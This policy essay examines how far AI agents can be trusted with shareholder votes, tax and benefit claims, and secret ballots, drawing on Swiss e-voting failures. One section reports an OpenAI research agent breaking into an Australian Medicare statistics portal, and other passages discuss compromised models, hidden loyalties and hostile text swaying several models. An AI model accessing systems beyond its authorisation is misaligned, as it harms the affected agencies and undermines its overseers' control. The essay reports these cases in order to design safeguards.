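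The lost votes were too few to change any result, but some of the people who had cast them said they had heard too late to vote another way. One, a former Basel politician living in France, stood outside the city hall with a sign reading "My vote doesn't count." The canton's government later upheld a complaint by a voter abroad and found that it had violated her political rights. She also wanted a ruling on whether officials had been careless, but the Federal Supreme Court declared that appeal inadmissible.

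The canton commissioned an external investigation and suspended its trials until the end of 2026. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after police specialists found indications that raised "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. No published findings from either investigation are known. At the end of November, the trials were still suspended, and Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) described the cause only as a technical breakdown.

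Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, an article by a researcher who has found several flaws in the Swiss Post system, makes the case for sabotage. Secure USB sticks commonly erase themselves after several wrong PINs, so anyone who had these three could have destroyed their contents without any technical skill. The researcher's guess from public documents about which passwords the sticks held may be wrong, but the sabotage argument doesn't depend on it.

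The failure of all three sticks at once suggests a shared cause, but it does not show that anyone intended it. The researcher doubts that it could happen by accident, and if each stick failed independently with probability 2%, all three would fail about once in 125,000 times. But the failures are not independent, because the sticks are the same model and the same staff prepared them on the same computer. A manufacturing fault or a preparation mistake could ruin all three.

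The federal government continued the national trials. On 11 March, the Chancellery welcomed the external investigation and saw no concrete reason to question further trials. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau then reviewed their procedures and added safeguards. On 17 April, the Chancellery called a repeat very unlikely and authorised the three cantons to offer online voting in June, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*. Swissinfo reported that the Chancellery also planned to study the results of the canton's investigation and, if necessary, ask the other cantons to do more. By 29 November, five cantons were offering online voting, and several planned to extend it.

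The Bundeskanzlei's risk assessment, updated after the failure, still rates the loss of votes already cast as unlikely and the remaining risk as acceptable. It explicitly defines that risk to include deliberate destruction of whatever is needed to decrypt the ballot box. Nobody had yet established why the sticks failed, so the confidence seems to have rested only on the new safeguards and the absence of the problem in other cantons.

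#### Dividing an agent's keys

People can sign a new configuration, but they cannot sign 3,000 votes a year with any care. The holders of an agent's everyday signing key should therefore mostly be computers under different people's control. One workable arrangement is a 2-of-3 key:

- The operator's computer holds one part and uses it when the agent proposes an act.
- A gateway run by another company holds the second, and uses it only if the act fits the mandate.
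- An independent custodian keeps the third offline, in case one of the others fails.

An administrator at the operator or the gateway company can then no longer vote alone. The custodian needs strict rules for releasing the third part of the key, because an insider at the operator could fake a gateway failure to obtain it. Putting a part on the principal's phone instead would mean an approval request for every act, and the principal already has the stronger power to cancel the mandate.

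Keys that open sealed instructions after a vote are better held by people, because each key is needed only once and there is time to gather the holders. A 3-of-5 key, which any three of five holders can use together, would work well.

The parts of the decryption key should be stored on devices from different manufacturers and in different buildings. The holders should decrypt a test message before voting opens and again shortly before it closes. If the second test fails, the operator should stop accepting instructions and tell every principal immediately, while they can still vote by another route. Basel-Stadt discovered its problem three days before the count and received about 250 more votes after announcing it.

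### Letting several models decide

The same idea can limit the power of whoever controls a model. Three models from different companies each evaluate the proposal and sign a decision, and the receiving body accepts a vote only if at least two of the signed decisions agree. An insider at one company who corrupts its model then cannot cast the vote alone. The receiving body should check the signatures itself, because an operator relaying the decisions could misreport them.

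If each model is compromised with probability 5%, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a shared cause that compromises all three. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 2.7%

The shared cause now accounts for about three-quarters of the risk. Adding two more models would only reduce the total to 2.1%, and no number of models could bring it below 2%. The operator would gain more from looking for what the models have in common.

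#### Why models from different companies fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models, which an operator would be most likely to choose, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

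The 60% figure suggests that different companies' models share blind spots, probably because developers train on much of the same public text and some also train on the outputs of a competitor's model. The figure comes from ordinary mistakes on test questions, so it doesn't estimate how often an attacker could compromise two models at once. A hostile passage in the proposal itself also reaches all three models and may sway more than one.

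Other shared causes lie outside the models. The operator may send all three the same biased instructions or the same faulty summary of the proposal. One administrator may hold the passwords to all three accounts. If the operator buys access through a reseller, the three may not be different models. An assessor should trace each decision back from the signature to the original document and list every person, company and program that appears in more than one of the three chains.

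The operator can also measure how often two models are wrong on the same case by testing them on cases whose answers follow from the mandate. If each model is wrong on 5% of 2,000 cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about five. If both are wrong on 40, the second model adds much less protection than it would if the errors were independent. A model's secret loyalty to a company would not show up in this count unless some of the cases involved that company.

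#### When honest models disagree

The 0.7% figure also assumes that the uncompromised models agree. If the decision on a merger is close, one uncompromised model may vote for it and the other against, so the compromised model decides the result. The chance that at least one of the three models is compromised is 14%, so a majority rule gives the least protection when a decision is close.

Requiring all three to agree would prevent this, but it has the same drawback as the IACR's 3-of-3 key, because a single compromised or unavailable model could block every vote. A reasonable middle course is to accept two matching decisions on routine proposals, require all three on the important ones listed in the mandate, and return any disagreement to the principal early enough for them to vote in person.

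## Deciding how much authority to allow, and recovering from failure

An agent that returns a disputed merger vote to the shareholder moves from deciding to advising. One agent can therefore have different amounts of authority for different acts, and the mandate should state the amount for each act it lists. Four steps cover most situations:

| Step | What the agent does | Property-tax example |
|---|---|---|
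| 1. Advise | Explains and recommends, and the principal acts | Tells the homeowner that the bill looks too high |
| 2. Draft for signature | Prepares the exact act, and the principal signs it | Completes the objection form |
| 3. Act with a waiting period | Files an act that takes effect later unless the principal objects | Files an objection that stays provisional for five days |
| 4. Act at once | Files an act that takes effect immediately | Asks the office for more time to send evidence |

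At step 3, the objection takes effect if the homeowner ignores the notice, whereas a form awaiting signature has no effect until they sign it. Step 3 therefore suits only acts that the mandate already allows. The wait also protects people less than it seems to. If 60% of principals read the notice in time and half of those recognise a wrong act, the wait stops only 30% of wrong acts.

The receiving body should enforce the delay, because a compromised operator could skip one that its own software enforces. It should also date the objection from the day it arrived, so that the delay doesn't make the objection late.

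### Four tests for moving up

Whether the principal can undo an act depends on when they find out about it. If a shareholder can change a vote only until the meeting closes, a notice that arrives the next day is too late. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If an appeal is due at midnight, the agent should file it at once, because the claimant can withdraw it later but may be unable to appeal after the deadline.

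To prove an error, the principal needs a signed record and a rule to compare it with. A pay limit is such a rule, but "support climate protection" is not, so shareholders should sign votes on such matters themselves. A large investor has too many votes to do this, so it would have to write fixed rules for most of them, sign the few that matter most, and let the agent abstain on the rest.

If the act must be secret, the agent should stay at step 1, because drafting a ballot leaves the voter's choice in the agent's records just as casting one does.

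The principal can't see how many others rely on the same model, but the receiving body can count them if each mandate names a configuration. At step 4, a shared flaw can affect thousands of people before anyone objects, whereas at step 3 one alert principal can warn the rest.

When the tests allow different levels of authority, the lowest should apply. For example, being able to change a vote is of little use to a shareholder who cannot tell that it was wrong.

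### Arguments for and against AI proxies

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI agents could greatly increase political participation. Few people have time to study dozens of ballot measures. An agent that knew a voter's views could help them decide on hundreds, and governments could ask voters for more than a yes or no. If everyone had equal access to such an agent, people who now vote less often, such as those with less money, would have more say. They describe letting the agent cast the vote as far more speculative.

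They also require that the agent not misread the voter or the ballot question, favour the company that built it, or be open to hacking. They worry that people who leave politics to agents will lose the habit of forming opinions through debate, and may come to accept the agent's version of their own views.

To avoid misreading voters, Schneier and Sanders suggest that the agent guess a voter's answer, check the guess with the voter and learn how often it needs to ask. An operator could use the same check before giving an agent more authority. If the agent guesses 95 of 100 decisions correctly, its true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%, though it may be higher on unfamiliar subjects. Schneier and Sanders would let each person choose how many errors to tolerate. That works for a tax claim, where the claimant bears most of the cost of an error, but errors in a shareholder's vote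 also affect everyone else bound by the result.

There is little evidence that easier voting would raise turnout. In the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel, 51% of the people registered for online voting used it on 29 November 2026, while overall turnout was 42%, according to Inside IT. But people who chose to register were probably already more inclined to vote, and they made their own voting choices rather than delegating them to an agent.

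Online groups such as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) could try personal agents sooner than governments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such agents for DAOs in February 2026. Many DAOs publish their votes, which makes errors easier to find, but a payment from the treasury may be impossible to recover.

Even an agent that nobody could hack would raise a question of legitimacy. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about, and nobody can follow how a language model made a million choices. Debate can also change what citizens want, whereas an agent starts from what they already wanted. This objection is much weaker in Case B, the tax and benefit claims. A claimant who sends an agent to argue with a benefits office gives up no part in collective decisions, and may gain an advocate they could not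 otherwise afford.

Andy Hall, who built and broke two voting agents, would keep AI as one adviser among several. Judging by their arguments about voting software, the scientists who signed the January 2026 statement against internet voting would presumably reject Case C, the secret ballot, because an agent adds another provider and another set of servers to the ones they already distrust.

### How Switzerland limits online voting

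The Swiss government requires online voting systems to address many of the same risks before people may vote with them. The main rules are in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Ordinance on Political Rights* and took effect in July 2022. The second column of the table adapts these rules to agents.

| Swiss rule | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| A canton's first licence covers at most five ballots | The first permission covers a few meetings or one tax year |
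| The canton needs a new authorisation before every ballot | The receiving body renews its list of approved configurations before each meeting or filing season |
| Independent experts examine the system before first use, after any fundamental change and at regular intervals | The same, with a new model version counted as a fundamental change |
| The canton publishes the source code, and evidence that the running programs come from it | The operator publishes the agent's instructions and rules, and remote attestation shows that they are in use |
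| At most 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's may take part | A cap limits the votes cast through agents |
| After an irregularity, the canton must count the defective votes or estimate their effect on the result | The operator must be able to list every act by a faulty configuration |

The 30% limit still applied when the Swiss government renewed four cantons' licences in June 2025 for trials up to June 2027. The Federal Act on Political Rights also allows the government to "exclude electronic voting at any time", in Legislationline's translation.

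Swiss cantons expand online voting in stages. Since September 2026, Lucerne has offered it only to its roughly 7,000 voters abroad, as Inside IT reports. From 2028, it plans to include residents of six municipalities, which would give about a quarter of its voters access. Nationally, online voting is still officially on trial, although 15 cantons have run more than 300 trials since 2004, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*.

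A version of this licensing regime for agents would share its weaknesses. A canton can get a longer licence after five successive ballots without problems, but a canton with a 10% chance of serious failure at each ballot would still meet that condition 59% of the time. Basel-Stadt had held its licence for three years when it failed to decrypt its votes in March 2026. Five national ballots also take more than a year, and a provider could replace an agent's model several times in that period.

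Outside testing helps only if it covers the right things. Swiss Post reported no critical flaws and one high-risk issue from its latest public test, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026), but the 2019 test had missed all three critical flaws. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment, *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026* (2026), lists possible mistakes by the government itself, including approving a defective system and exceeding the legal caps.

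The ordinance also forbids voting by proxy in online ballots. The ordinance does not mention AI, but an agent that chose and cast somebody's vote would seem to break the ban.

### What a cap on delegated votes does

If a fault switches 5% of all votes from one side to the other, the margin moves by ten percentage points. A cap limits this damage, but only if it counts the right thing. Agents can vote every time, while many people do not. If agents hold a share c of the voting power and always vote, and a share t of the remaining votes is cast, the agents' share of the votes cast is

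c / (c + (1 − c) × t)

With c at 10% and t at 40%, agents cast 22% of the votes, and a fault that reversed all of them could move the margin by up to 43 points. The cap should therefore apply to votes cast, with a smaller cap for each model so that agents running on a single model can't fill the whole allowance.

The organisation also needs a rule for close results. Suppose a merger passes by 52% to 48%, and agents running on one model cast three of the 52 points. If a fault had switched all three, the correct result would be 49% to 51%. The organisation should hold a result for checking if the margin is less than twice the share that one model's agents cast for the winning side. It should also add those agents' share of abstentions to this threshold, without doubling it, because a fault might have turned votes against the winning side into abstentions.

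This rule could even work for secret ballots if the authority publishes a separate total for each voting method. Swiss cantons already publish separate results for online votes.

Caps are hard to enforce against agents that do not declare themselves. An operator could also set up several companies to get around a per-operator limit, so the receiving body should count configurations as well as company names.

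### Why notice needs a deadline

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

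| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

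Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

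No principal had authorised this agent to deal with Services Australia, so the case is little evidence of how often delegated agents will break in somewhere, but it is better evidence about notifying those affected. A deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have removed most of the 29 days before the email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had yet to find the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An operator of agents with binding authority should therefore compare decisions with receipts every day, as well as have a deadline for reporting what it finds.

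OpenAI added to the delay by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the email. Government staff later worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

A workable rule would require the operator to tell the receiving body and every affected principal within 72 hours of discovering a fault, or sooner if a vote or filing deadline falls before then. EU data-protection law generally gives companies the same time to report a breach to the regulator. The notice should go to a named duty officer, and the operator should telephone if nobody acknowledges it. Principals should hear at the same time as the receiving body, even if the cause is still unknown, because they may need to act before the investigation ends.

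### Stopping, reversing and restarting

Suppose an update causes 5,000 claims agents to withdraw their principals' appeals whenever a letter from the benefits office contains a common phrase. The mandates forbid withdrawal, but the operator's gateway and the office's check both fail. Recovery could work like this:

1. The office rejects all new acts signed with the faulty configuration's key. The agents can still draft, but only for a person to check and sign.
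2. The operator uses its logs to list every act since the update and notifies the claimants.
3. The office extends their deadlines and gives them 30 days from the notice to object to any act on the list.
4. It reinstates all the withdrawn appeals without waiting for objections. Claimants who wanted to withdraw can confirm it.
5. After an outside test, the agents restart at step 2 of the ladder. They return to step 3 only when their drafts have proved reliable.

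The objection period has to start with the notice, because a 30-day period that began with the act would run out during a delay like the 83-day one in Australia. Reinstating all the dropped appeals makes sense here because few claimants would have wanted to drop them. If a fault instead causes agents to file poorly argued appeals, the office should keep those appeals open and let claimants improve them.

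How many agents to suspend after a failure depends on which components they share. When Basel-Stadt stopped its online voting trials, three other cantons could continue because the failure involved Basel-Stadt's USB sticks and was unrelated to the shared voting system, according to Swissinfo. If the fault lies in a model, every operator using that model should suspend the agents that run on it. If the cause is unknown, the suspension should cover every agent that shares a component that might have failed.

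#### Reversing votes

A shareholder can replace a wrong vote before the meeting closes. Afterwards, a company cannot let shareholders disown votes just because they object, since they could then wait to see how a merger affected the share price before deciding. They should have to show that the vote broke the mandate. If enough votes broke it to change the result, the company should repeat the ballot or ask a court to decide. A DAO should delay large payments for longer than the notice period, because it may not be able to get the money back.

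#### Keeping a human route open

Claimants must be able to reach a person when their agents stop. If all 5,000 call and the office can take 400 extra calls a day, the last callers will wait more than two working weeks. The office should extend deadlines by at least that long and rehearse a suspension before it needs one.

Charging people to deal with staff would keep the queue shorter, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures, though quick to introduce, often make access to public services less equal. The office should at least waive any fee while the agents are suspended.

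### Who bears the loss

Loosemore points out that calling one party the principal and the other the agent does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Until courts or legislators do, the contracts have to. A fair division would follow who could have prevented the loss:

- The principal bears the result of an act within the mandate, even if it turns out badly.
- The operator pays for acts outside the mandate, and for faults in its instructions, gateway or keys.
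- The provider reimburses the operator if an unannounced change to the model caused the loss.
- The receiving body bears the loss if it accepted an act without checking the mandate.

The principal should not have to work out which company was at fault. The operator should pay first and recover the money from the others. In Case B, the office should also waive penalties for errors that the agent caused, unless the claimant knew about them.

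Operators need enough insurance or reserves to cover many losses at once. If 5,000 claimants each lose €300 because of the same fault, the operator owes €1.5 million. An operator that had planned for independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000 would have expected about five such losses, or €1,500. Compensation cannot correct a wrong election result, so it is no reason to allow an agent more authority over votes.

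### The highest defensible step in each case

In Case A (shareholder voting), an agent can reach step 3 if a fixed rule determines the vote, because the shareholder can check the vote and change it before the meeting closes. In Case B, the right step depends on the act. Asking for more time can hardly hurt the claimant, but a tax return contains statements the taxpayer is responsible for, so the taxpayer should read and sign it.

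In Case C, the voter should mark the ballot alone. Even advice carries some risk, because a slanted model could mislead many voters in the same direction, but each voter can still reject its advice.

| Requirement | Case A: shares | Case B: tax and benefits | Case C: secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Fixed voting rules, with other votes returned for signature | A complete list of acts, with limits and bans | Advice only |
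| Limits outside the model | The gateway recalculates each fixed-rule vote | The gateway and the office both enforce the limits | The agent cannot reach the voting site or credential |
| Hostile text | The agent judges proposals in both sides' words | The agent treats letters and attachments as untrusted | The agent shows both sides' arguments, with sources |
| Offers and payments | The agent never trades a vote, and the operator discloses its interests | The claimant decides on settlements, and the operator discloses its fees | The agent reports offers, and the operator discloses political payments |
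| Coercion | Employers see only totals | The claimant can cancel the mandate privately | The agent never learns the final choice |
| Checking | The vote counter sends a signed receipt | The office sends the claimant a full copy | The voter uses the election's own checks, without the agent |
| Provider changes | A new model version needs new approval | One configuration handles the whole claim | The operator tests each new version for political slant |
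| Insiders and keys | No single company can sign a vote | No single company can file, and the claimant confirms new bank details | Two people approve changes to the agent's instructions |
| Caps | A limit on each model's share of votes cast, and checks on close results | Limits on sums and filings, and on the number of claimants until tests are complete | No ballots cast by agents |
| Notice of faults | Within 72 hours, and before voting closes | Within 72 hours, with longer deadlines | Before polls close if possible, with corrected advice |
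| Recovery | The shareholder votes again, or the company repeats an affected ballot | The office reverses the act and keeps a human route open | Nobody can correct one voter's cast ballot |
| Loss | The operator pays first | The operator pays first, and the office waives penalties | Money cannot restore a vote |
| **Highest defensible step** | **Step 3** for fixed rules, **step 2** for votes that need judgement | **Step 4** for requests for more time and urgent appeals, **step 3** for other objections and appeals, **step 2** for tax returns, new claims, settlements and withdrawals | **Step 1** |
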